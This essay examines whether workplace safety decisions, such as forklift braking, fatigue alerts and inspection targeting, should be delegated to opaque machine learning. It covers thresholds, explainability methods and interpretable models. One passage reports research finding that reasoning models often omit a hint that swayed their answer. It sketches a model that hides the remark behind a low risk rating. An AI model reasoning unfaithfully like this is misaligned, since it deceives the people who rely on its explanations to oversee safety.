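# Whether safety-critical decisions at work should be delegated to machine learning systems that people do not fully understand

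## Which safety decisions are being given to machine learning, and how much of each decision?

Occupational safety is the prevention of death, injury and illness caused by work. Much of it depends on decisions, such as whether a trench needs shoring before anyone climbs in or whether a driver is too tired for another run. A decision is safety-critical if getting it wrong can kill or seriously injure someone.

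Employers make most of these decisions. The law in most countries treats the employer as the duty holder, the person or organisation responsible for workers' safety. Employers act through managers, supervisors and safety professionals. Workers also make some of the decisions, often within a second, as when a driver brakes. Labour inspectorates, the government bodies that enforce safety law, decide which workplaces to check.

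Employers and inspectorates have begun to hand parts of their safety decisions to machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these systems only make suggestions, while others apply a brake themselves. Delegation means letting a system make a decision, or influence it so strongly that people rarely depart from the system's output.

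### What "reasonably practicable" asks of an employer

British law shows why a safety decision is never purely technical. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), this means weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) Risk here includes both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

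In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between a small risk and a large sacrifice. An employer can therefore owe its workers a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is worth in money. HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not. It has no simple formula for the cases in between and asks for judgement.

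Part of that judgement concerns values. Before an analyst can compare both sides in pounds, somebody must decide how much preventing a crushed hand is worth. Somebody must also decide how far the cost may exceed the benefit before the excess counts as gross, a margin that HSE allows to grow with the size of the risk. So two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it needs another guard. For familiar hazards, inspectors mostly avoid this problem by comparing an employer's measures with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, in which case inspectors have to work from first principles.

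### How a learned system reaches a decision

In *You vs. the Robot Factory*, Sadowski (2025) prefers the term "trained algorithm" to "artificial intelligence" because the first describes a process, while the second refers vaguely to any software that seems to mimic people. He adds that a self-driving forklift can run on rigidly programmed rules, without a trained algorithm.

The South Korean builder DL E&C uses a written rule of that older kind to protect workers from heat. Thermometers on its sites trigger a warning at a felt temperature of 35°C and a severe warning at 38°C, when the company stops work for the people affected (김, 2026, *DL이앤씨, AI로 현장위험 사전예측⋯스마트 안전망 구축*). Anyone with the same thermometer can check whether the alarm should have gone off.

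Programmers have no comparable rule for recognising a person in a camera image. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the hypothetical example of an experienced warehouse driver whose new forklift uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. When a colleague walks out from behind some boxes, the AI does not detect anyone, so the driver has to brake by hand and stops a few metres short. The truck has kept no record that would let the driver or a safety representative tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, poor training data or a flaw in the AI. Ståhl and Romani write for the European Trade Union Confederation, which wants stronger rules, and their hypothetical case is not evidence of how often such brakes fail. It is useful as a simple example of delegation, because a learned detector both decides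 whether a person is in the truck's path and applies the brake.

In outline, developers would build such a detector by collecting many thousands of images from moving trucks and labelling each one according to whether a person is in the path. The model is a mathematical function that uses a very large number of adjustable values to turn an image into a score between 0 and 1. Training software compares that score with the label, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. The developers then freeze the values and test the model on labelled images that they held back. No one ever writes down what a person looks like. Engineers can print out every value in the finished model and still be unable to explain why one image scored 0.9 and another 0.2. This is one form of opacity, which means that people cannot follow or explain how a system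 gets from its input to its output.

Before a score can stop a truck, somebody has to set a threshold, the score at which the brake comes on. Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A miss is a danger that the system fails to flag, and a false alarm is a warning or a stop when there is no danger.

As an invented example, suppose the detector scores 10,000 moments in a shift, and a person is in the truck's path in 100 of them. With the threshold at 0.5, the truck fails to brake in 10 of those 100 moments and brakes 20 times when nobody is there. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 cuts the misses from 10 to 2 but raises the needless stops from 20 to 100. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while a better model or camera could reduce both.

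The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and the scores are accurate probabilities (a person is present in 5% of the moments that score 0.05), then at a score of *p* the expected harm of not braking is *p* × *k* and the expected harm of braking for nothing is 1 − *p*. Braking is better when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). Setting the threshold at 0.5 therefore means treating a missed person and a needless stop as equally bad, while setting it at 0.05 means treating the miss as 19 times as bad.

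Most people would want a *k* far above 19 where a miss can kill, but not an unlimited one, because a truck with a threshold of zero never moves. False alarms also do some harm. A hard stop can throw a load, and drivers who get too many false alarms start looking for a way to turn the system off. Training images can't determine what *k* should be, however many there are. Choosing *k* is the same sort of decision as judging what is reasonably practicable, except that a developer or buyer may make it once, as a default setting, for every aisle and shift in which the truck will run.

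### Four degrees of delegation

Systems also differ in how much room they leave for somebody to decide otherwise. The forklift's detector could work at any of four degrees.

| Degree | What the system does | The forklift's detector at this degree |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Gives an output that a person may use or ignore | A light comes on in the cab, and the driver decides whether to brake |
| Ranks | Puts cases in order, so that people attend to the top of the list | Software sorts the week's close calls, and a safety manager reviews the first twenty |
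| Acts unless overridden | Carries out its output unless a person steps in | The truck slows, and the driver can cancel the slowing |
| Acts alone | Carries out its output before any person could step in | The truck stops at once |

Writing procedures and risk assessments is the use of machine learning closest to advice. GS, a South Korean conglomerate, has built AIR (AI Risk Assessment). A user enters the details of a job, and AIR analyses the hazards and precautions, then produces a risk assessment and a checklist. *GS ‘안전 AI’ 한전 협력사 52곳에 보급...250개 현장서 먼저 썼다* (전, 2026) reports that GS has used AIR at more than 250 sites and arranged to try it from October 2026 at 52 small and medium-sized firms that work with the national electricity company. Other safety professionals get their drafts from general-purpose language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The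 trade magazine ISHN printed one person's guess that 50–60% of professionals use ChatGPT to write documents such as procedures for entering confined spaces.

Whoever signs such a document can rewrite it, but they can only correct errors they know enough to recognize. Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* describes an experienced engineer who asked an AI system about rupture disks, thin membranes that burst to relieve excess pressure in a chemical reactor. The system gave him data for pressure relief valves, which are a different device. He saw the error at once but worries that less experienced colleagues would not. If one of them copies the answer into a procedure, the system has made the decision, no matter who signs the procedure.

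Inspectorates use models to rank workplaces because they oversee far more of them than they can visit. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority supervises over 220,000 enterprises. *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024), a case study from the European Union's agency for safety at work (EU-OSHA), describes inspectors who combine tip-offs and official reports with their own expertise. EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* examines Norway's software tool for picking out high-risk companies and concludes that a mixture of artificial and human intelligence is likely to work best.

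South Korea's labour ministry has a model of the same kind on a larger scale. According to Guava News' *MoEL Accelerates Labor Administration Innovation with AI* (2026), which condenses a Korean press report, the model learned from accident and inspection records across 3 million workplaces and picks out the 19,000 with the highest risk, or about 0.6%. The ministry probably chose that cut-off more to suit the number of staff available than to balance missed dangers against false alarms. The workplace ranked 19,001st may be almost as dangerous as the one above it. Officials can still use their judgement about the 19,000, but the ranking may be the whole decision for the other 2.98 million unless a complaint or an accident draws attention to them.

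People do not always follow such a list. Inspectors had checked only 37% of the large construction sites that a South Korean government AI system flagged as high-risk, according to an October news report, 이데일리's *‘AI 위험 신호’ 뜬 대형 건설현장…안전점검은 37% 그쳐* (2026). Officials may have reviewed the flags and disagreed, in which case they had delegated little of the decision, or they may have had too few inspectors.

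Fatigue cameras are the familiar example of monitoring people. A camera in the cab faces the driver, and a model scores signs such as drooping eyelids or a wandering gaze and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Nobody approves the alarm beforehand, but it only advises, because the driver still chooses whether to pull over. If an employer connects the same score to the shift rota or the engine, the same model is given more of the decision. DL E&C plans to use a broader kind of monitoring on its building sites from 2027. 김 describes software that combines entry records, weather and the routes of heavy machinery with workers' locations and behaviour. It selects the situations that need attention first and calls up a mobile camera so that control-room staff can look. This is ranking, because the software selects where staff look and they judge what they see.

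Machine learning is given the largest share of the decision when it controls machines, mainly because there is no time for anything else. A forklift moving at 10 km/h covers almost three metres in a second, and a driver can easily need that second to notice a hazard and reach the pedal. Nobody can approve the detector's decision to stop in advance, and hardly anyone could cancel it. If the detector fails to stop the forklift, a driver may still be able to brake, as the driver did in Ståhl and Romani's case. A self-driving forklift like the one Sadowski discusses has no driver, so a pedestrian the detector misses has to jump clear.

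### How widely employers use AI for safety

The most recent figures come from surveys of safety professionals, mostly American, and software companies were involved in two of the three largest. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), a professional body, surveyed nearly 1,000 people in July and August 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (2026) reports that 86% of them placed their organisations in an "exploratory" or "transformative" phase of AI use, and that two-thirds of that group had started within the past two years. The 86% includes organisations that are still only researching the technology, which count as exploratory according to EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026). Respondents also cited obstacles, including limited or early-stage investment (74%), the quality of their data (62%),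 and the lack of a clear owner or priority for AI in their organisation (59%).

The National Safety Council, an American nonprofit, ran its survey early in 2026 with Wolters Kluwer Enablon, which sells safety software. Of 1,053 respondents, 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes and 62% reported moderate or limited use (National Safety Council, *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly*, 2026). Another 16% were exploring or piloting it, and 2% neither used it nor planned to (Occupational Health & Safety, *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation*, 2026). If the Council counted those exploring AI as users, as ASSP does, its total would be 98%, compared with ASSP's 86%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In the Council's survey, 65% of respondents named overreliance on AI as a key risk.

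VelocityEHS, another software vendor, surveyed 1,008 professionals in March 2026. *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*, in Canadian Occupational Safety, reports that 44% of them called AI and automation the biggest force shaping their profession's future. The company's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in AI adoption, welcomed the finding that safety leaders trust AI, because "you obviously need the trust before you can get the adoption".

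All these figures count organisations rather than decisions. A firm counts as a user whether it summarises accident reports with a chatbot or fits its forklifts with brakes controlled by machine learning. ASSP's respondents mostly described uses closer to the first, such as preparing reports, tailoring training and analysing incidents, though some mentioned predictive analytics and real-time alerts. Figures for workers are much lower, though older. EU-OSHA's *Artificial intelligence and workplace safety and health* cites a 2022 survey in which 5% of EU workers used machines or robots that incorporate AI. In the same survey, 25% said that technology supervised or monitored their work, but much of that technology may not have used machine learning.

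### The moral question

The case for delegation starts from the fact that people tire and apply different standards on a Monday morning than at the end of a double shift. A detector applies the same threshold all night and on every truck in the fleet. Only evidence on outcomes can show whether this consistency prevents injuries.

A learned system can also make the same kind of error consistently. It responds to patterns in its training examples and may not account for what is different about the current situation, such as boxes in an unusual place or a colleague crouching to pick something up. This is one reason ASSP wants safety professionals to oversee AI, so that decisions take account of context. When people do not understand how a system works, its errors are harder to foresee and to explain afterwards to the person injured. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health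 includes workers' ability to understand how a system operates in its principles of ethical AI at work, along with clear responsibility when something goes wrong.

When a wrong decision can kill or injure a worker, the moral question is whether a machine learning system's consistency and lack of fatigue can outweigh its opacity and poor handling of context, and if so, for which decisions.

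## What do people fail to understand about these systems?

People may not understand a system because the supplier keeps its workings secret, because they lack the training to follow how it works, or because it is too complex even for its developers. Each of these problems calls for a different response. Jenna Burrell distinguished them in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016).

If a supplier refuses to disclose a forklift detector's training images and test results, a contract or a law could require it to. The owner of COMPAS, a system American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, also keeps its workings secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) judges from the system's documentation that people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it.

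Some people don't understand these systems because they lack training that others have. A warehouse manager who can't read a detector's code, for example, can take a course or hire somebody who can read it.

Disclosure and training don't remove the problem of complexity, because nobody can work through the millions of multiplications in a network. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call this opacity in practice. They say some systems are also opaque in principle, for instance because nobody can match their inner layers to anything meaningful. In their view, nearly all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways. Even so, a law that forced the forklift's maker to publish everything would let experts test the detector far better.

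### What the driver, the employer and the investigator need to know

Even when people don't understand a system because it is complex, they may be missing different things: how the model works in general, why it gave a particular output, or when it will fail. In the forklift case, where the truck failed to brake for a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, the people involved need different parts of this knowledge.

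The driver mostly needs to know when the brake will fail. A driver who knows that the detector often misses people who crouch can slow down near the packing benches without knowing why it misses them. Testers can find such failures by crouching, carrying boxes and walking behind shrink-wrapped pallets in front of a truck. An explanation of why the detector fails might suggest which tests to run, but the driver doesn't need it to use the results.

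The employer needs the same knowledge for the whole site, including changes it has not made yet. If the detector depends heavily on reflective strips, a new uniform could make it miss more people, and the employer would want to know that before ordering the uniform. Nobody can test every future uniform, so some general understanding of how the model works is valuable. A training set with few images of crouching people is a reason to suspect a weakness, but only a test can confirm it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "training opacity" for experts' inability to tell how the training data produced the model's values.

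An accident investigator asks why the truck failed to brake on one occasion. The difficulty is what Hatherley calls "inference opacity", meaning that experts can't tell why the model turned an input into its output. But much of what the investigator needs to know is more ordinary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how programmers wrote it in code, and how the program ran on a given occasion, including its hardware and input data.

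Suppose the truck had stored the camera image, the detector's score, the threshold and the version of the model. If the image is black, the camera failed. If it shows the colleague clearly and the score was 0.03 against a threshold of 0.05, the model failed. Nobody has to understand the network to settle that. The record does not explain why the score was 0.03, which the supplier would want to know in order to prevent the next miss. (Whether people need such explanations before they can justifiably rely on a system is a separate question, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that independent checks can sometimes be enough.)

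### How an update can change the brake

A driver's knowledge of the brake can also go out of date as soon as developers retrain the model behind it. Developers retrain models to cope with distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used, such as new racking or winter light. Hatherley argues that retraining creates "update opacity", where experts cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

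Suppose that 100 people step into the truck's path during a test. The old detector catches 90 of them and the new one catches 95. The new detector may have caught 8 of the 10 people the old one missed, but missed 3 of the 90 the old one caught. A driver who has spent a year learning where the truck reliably stops could now wrongly expect it to stop in those 3 cases. A supplier's notice that detection has risen from 90% to 95% would not reveal these new failures.

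Computer scientists measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 87 out of 90, or about 97%. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates disrupted people's expectations of a system and the joint performance of person and machine fell sharply. Performance recovers as people learn how the new version behaves, but on a forklift they would be learning this around pedestrians. Developers can aim for higher compatibility, though this tends to reduce how much an update improves the model.

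Copies of a model can also diverge. If two depots each retrain the same detector on their own images, an agency driver who works at both may find that identical trucks react differently to the same scene.

Suppliers could issue a card with each update, listing changes in the training data and in the model's known limitations. Hatherley doubts that such general information would help much in a particular situation, and frequent updates would make the cards hard to maintain. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it. A supplier can still run the old and new versions on the same stored images and list every case where their outputs differ. Drivers most need to know where the behaviour changed, and the list shows this for those images even if nobody can explain the change.

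### What explanations made afterwards can show

The usual remedy for inference opacity is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output afterwards. One of the best-known methods is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain why a forklift image scored 0.03, LIME would make many copies of the image with different patches greyed out and run the detector on each. It would then fit a weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to the copies most similar to the original. A large positive weight on the colleague's helmet would mean that the helmet raised the score, while a negative weight on the boxes would mean that they lowered it.

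Greying out patches of one image and fitting a weighted sum to the detector's responses can give an investigator a useful lead. The result describes how the detector reacts to small alterations of that image, but a truck in a warehouse doesn't encounter greyed-out patches. A weighted sum also can't represent the effect of inputs that matter only in combination.

An explanation that gives each input its own separate effect can hide how inputs work together. Suppose an inspectorate's model adds 40 points to a workplace's risk score if it has both night shifts and forklifts, and nothing otherwise. Half of all workplaces have night shifts, half have forklifts, and the two are unrelated. On average, workplaces with night shifts score 20 points more than those without. The explanation will therefore show an effect of 20 points for night shifts, although the true effect is 40 points where there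 are forklifts and zero where there are none. Even the best explanation of this form accounts for only two-thirds of the variation in the model's scores.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured this kind of loss on real data. They trained four kinds of opaque model on 13 tables of data, on subjects such as wine quality and diabetes, and tried to rebuild each model's predictions by adding up the effects that an explanation method reported. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the model's average output. LIME scored 0.540. SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the inputs using a formula from game theory, scored 0.798. When the researchers rescaled the effects to fit the model, LIME rose to 0.762, so it had captured much of the pattern but understated the size of the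 effects.

These figures measure how well explanations convey a whole model, so a score of 0.798 does not mean that 80% of individual explanations are right. But they show that a standard explanation can leave out a substantial part of a model's behaviour. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and found that some widely used quality measures gave the damaged ones better scores. A vendor's high score for explanation quality may therefore be weak evidence that its explanations are good.

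Rudin makes a more basic objection to such methods, which is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may use different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, without using race itself.

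For images, developers often use saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced the output. In an example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. On a forklift, a map that highlights the colleague's torso would show that the torso affected the score without showing why the score stayed low. Hatherley cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained models.

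A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "had the vest been orange, the truck would have braked." Engineers can check such a statement by editing the image and running the detector again, so it can be strictly true of the model. But many such statements may be true at once. Perhaps an orange vest would have raised the score from 0.03 to 0.30, while moving one box 20 centimetres would have raised it to 0.08, which is also over the threshold. The employer could respond by changing the uniforms or the stacking rules, but could not tell from either statement which change would prevent more misses in other aisles.

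None of these methods explains an update either, because each describes a single version of the model. Hatherley would like researchers to develop "bi-factual" explanations, which would explain why one version braked and another did not, but he expects these to be approximations too.

### Looking inside the network and reading its reasoning

Some researchers study the network's internal workings directly. The individual numbers inside a network rarely correspond to anything recognisable, so researchers train a second model to rewrite them as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They look at which inputs activate a feature, then switch it off to see whether the output changes. In a forklift detector, they might find a feature for reflective strips and show that the detection score falls sharply without it. That would be better evidence of what the detector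 depends on than a highlighted picture, but it would not show that they had found every feature that matters.

The method has produced its best-known results on language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the sum while others worked out that it ended in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an investigator could not count on it after an accident.

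The addition example is also a reason for caution about the explanations language models give of their own answers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a safety manager who receives a risk assessment with several paragraphs of this reasoning may take it as a record of how the model reached its rating.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages may not apply to them.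 The same thing could easily happen in safety work. A manager might mention in a request that the company has always rated a job as low risk. The model could return a low rating because of that remark, then justify it with a page about guards and training that leaves the remark out.

Written reasoning is still useful as an argument to check. An engineer can catch a false statement about a chemical whether or not the statement influenced the rating.

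### Does safety require a black box?

Rudin proposes using interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow how they reach each output, instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). Such a trade-off would matter in safety work, where less accuracy can mean more injuries.

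COMPAS, again the main example, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a learned model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of both kinds of error, so the extra complexity gained nothing in that case. Short models are also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison does not test simple models against the best that machine learning can do.

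Rudin also gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and if that set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. That such sets are often large is a conjecture, and finding the simple model can take a great deal of computing and expert time. The effort can be worthwhile, though. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team could interpret the results, which let them correct errors in the data, and this improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

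Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly find that interpretable models are about as accurate as opaque ones, though some find a small loss of accuracy. They often use additive models, which fit a separate curve to each input and add up the results, so an inspector could see how much a workplace's past injuries contributed to its score. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) describes one comparison of such models, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer et al., 2025), as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

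In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments on yes-or-no predictions, opaque models scored an average of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900 on a measure of how often a model ranks a positive case above a negative one. If the same scores held for inspections, then across 1,000 pairs of workplaces, each with one that will have a serious accident and one that won't, the opaque model would rank the dangerous workplace higher in 917 pairs and the additive model in 900. An inspectorate might reasonably accept 17 more misranked pairs in exchange for a model whose mistakes its staff can spot.

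Choosing an interpretable model takes some work. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. For predicting a quantity, such as next year's number of injuries, two methods usually did best. For yes-or-no predictions, the best method varied so much between tables that they found no reliable way to choose one in advance. Newer designs may do better than older ones. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network with interpretable features that beat established interpretable models on nearly all the tables tested, though it fell short of the best opaque models on two. The established models had therefore been losing some accuracy, much of it avoidable.

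People can also expect too much of a model labelled "interpretable". Some additive models include joint effects for pairs of inputs, such as night shifts and forklifts together, which would fix the failure in the example above. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that the surfaces representing these joint effects are often so irregular that practitioners can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's simpler version was nearly as accurate as these models on six tables of data.

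Rudin's argument is strongest for data such as injury records. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used machine learning to study how the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration could choose workplaces to inspect. They estimated that ranking workplaces by expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as ranking them by how many an inspection would avert. Expected injuries are simpler to predict, and an additive model is a natural choice for predicting them. The general comparisons use tables of data on other subjects, so an inspectorate would need to try both interpretable and black-box models on its own records. One of Rudin's proposals would make this comparison mandatory by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

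Interpretable models are harder to build for camera images than for tables, because a table has meaningful columns, such as headcount and past injuries, while a single pixel means nothing by itself. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, although additive models remain competitive on tables. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in vision but argues that developers can make the networks themselves more interpretable. The main example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up these similarities to classify the bird, so the comparisons it displays are part of its actual computation. Researchers built such networks from opaque ones, and the new networks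 were about as accurate as the originals. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that Rudin co-wrote, extends the claim to the most difficult vision benchmarks.

A forklift detector could use the same design, but it would help least when the detector misses someone, which is when people most need an explanation. When the truck stops, the display could show that a patch of the image resembled a shoulder in a training image. After a miss, it could show only that nothing resembled a person closely enough. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, and people can't follow how it computes that measure.

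A fully interpretable alternative for the forklift is a laser scanner that stops the truck whenever any object comes within a set distance. The scanner does not need to recognise a person, so an unusual posture matters much less. But it also stops for pallets and hanging plastic, which could mean constant false alarms in a crowded aisle. A machine learning system would stop less often because it can tell a person from a box, but its workings are opaque.

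Rudin's argument is weakest for language. A model that drafts a procedure for entering a confined space has no short list of meaningful columns as its input, and three rules or a set of curves could not write the document. Checking the text is more practical here than explaining the model. An engineer who gets pressure figures for a rupture disk from a model can catch an error by comparing them with the manufacturer's data sheet, even if the model's reasoning looks sound.

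## Do these systems make work safer than human judgement does?

The main argument for delegating safety decisions to machine learning is that it would prevent deaths and injuries. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The system causes less expected harm than the available alternative.
2. Somebody has shown this for the setting in which the system will work.
3. Delegation sacrifices nothing of greater moral weight.
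4. Refusing to delegate therefore costs lives or limbs for no good reason.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. For the forklift's detector, it is the expected number of misses times the average harm of a miss, plus the expected number of false alarms times the average harm of a false alarm. The calculation does not include whether anyone understands the detector. A worker whose foot is crushed gains little from the driver being able to explain why he braked late. Anyone who prefers a human with a worse record has to justify the extra injuries.

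A system should be compared with the best available alternative, which isn't always an unaided person. A warehouse considering a learned brake could also buy a laser scanner or put a barrier between the trucks and the walkway. The brake has to do better than both of these, as well as better than a tired driver. Occasional failures don't rule it out, because perfect judgement isn't available.

Researchers can test the claims about harm against evidence, but the claim about moral weight also depends on what employers owe their workers, which injury counts cannot settle.

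### How often people miss things

Fatigue is one of the easier human weaknesses to measure. From 2011, an Australian freight company fitted its trucks with cameras that at first recorded drivers without alerting anyone. Trained reviewers watched the clips and confirmed fatigue events, in which the driver's eyes were closed for at least 1.5 seconds, on 3.74% of trips. The rate was 56 events per 1,000 hours of driving. The average event lasted 2.5 seconds, during which the truck travelled about 37 metres.

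Tired drivers start to drive worse before their eyes close. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of research on pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, describes a study in which Mollicone and colleagues predicted the fatigue of 106 truck drivers from their sleep and counted how often the drivers braked hard. Each extra point on the fatigue scale went with 7.8% more hard braking. The median score was 5.9, and in the 5% of driving hours with the highest predicted fatigue, the score was at least 12.8. If the increase compounds with each point, drivers brake hard about 1.7 times as often at 12.8 as at 5.9.

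Many people keep driving when they know they are tired. The Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles* cites a finding that one in five Australians say they have driven while struggling to keep their eyes open.

Experienced professionals can also miss things because they don't think to look for them. Norwegian labour inspectors work through checklists written by the inspectorate's experts. *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment* (Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2023) compares 69 visits on which seven inspectors used checklists generated by machine learning with 171 visits on which the same inspectors used the ordinary ones. In hotels and restaurants, the inspectors found an average of 9.0 violations with the machine-generated lists and 7.5 with the ordinary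 ones. If both sets of businesses were equally law-abiding, inspectors using the ordinary lists missed at least one violation in six. The inspectors also said that the new lists led them to violations they would not normally have thought of.

### Why a consistent system can do more harm than an erratic person

A system that never tires can still do worse than a person. Suppose a colleague is in a forklift's path 1,000 times in a year, standing 900 times and crouching 100 times. The detector recognises everyone who stands and nobody who crouches. It is perfectly consistent, giving the same result for the same scene at any hour, but it misses 100 people. The driver overlooks one person in 20 at random, whatever their posture, and would react differently almost 10% of the time if shown the same scene twice. Yet the driver misses only 50 people.

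The same distinction applies to numerical judgements, such as a risk score for a workplace. The average squared error of a set of scores is the square of their bias (how far they are off on average) plus their variance (how much they scatter). If an inspector's scores are right on average but scatter with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average squared error is 100. A system that always scores 20 points too low has an average squared error of 400, because consistency removes scatter but not bias. An inspectorate can also reduce scatter without a machine. Averaging the scores of four such inspectors who work independently cuts the average squared error from 100 to 25.

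A consistent error is easier to find and correct than a driver's unpredictable lapses. A tester could discover the problem with crouching in an afternoon, and a better model would fix it on every truck. Until someone finds it, though, every truck with that model has the same fault, and the packers who work at low shelves bear the whole risk.

A detector that is worse than the driver can still make the warehouse safer if it works alongside the driver. If the truck stops when either of them reacts, the only people at risk are those who crouch and whom the driver also overlooks. The driver overlooks 5% of the 100 people who crouch, so misses fall from 50 to 5. But this assumes that the driver keeps watching as carefully as before. If the driver comes to rely on the brake and overlooks half the people who crouch, misses go back up to 50, the same as without the detector.

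### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

Judging whether a particular system reduces harm therefore requires evidence, and some of the best evidence on actual injuries comes from the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made 30,273 inspections in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Current Enforcement Summary*. Together with its state partners, OSHA inspects less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee.

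From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that listed the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates, using figures from two years earlier. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which to visit. Johnson and colleagues used this random selection to compare 6,977 cases in which OSHA assigned a workplace for inspection with 9,164 in which it did not.

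Each inspection led to an estimated 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep somebody off work) over five years, a fall of 9%. Being assigned to inspection reduced injuries by only 3.5%, but after four years OSHA had inspected 78% of the assigned workplaces, and it had also inspected 28% of the others.

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, interprets the result more cautiously in its review, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The review relies on the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance, in which each inspection led to 0.8 fewer injuries over four years. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". Even so, if inspections do prevent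 injuries, it matters which workplaces are inspected. At the study's estimate of about $53,500 in social cost per serious injury, preventing 0.8 injuries would save about $43,000, while an inspection costs roughly $3,400.

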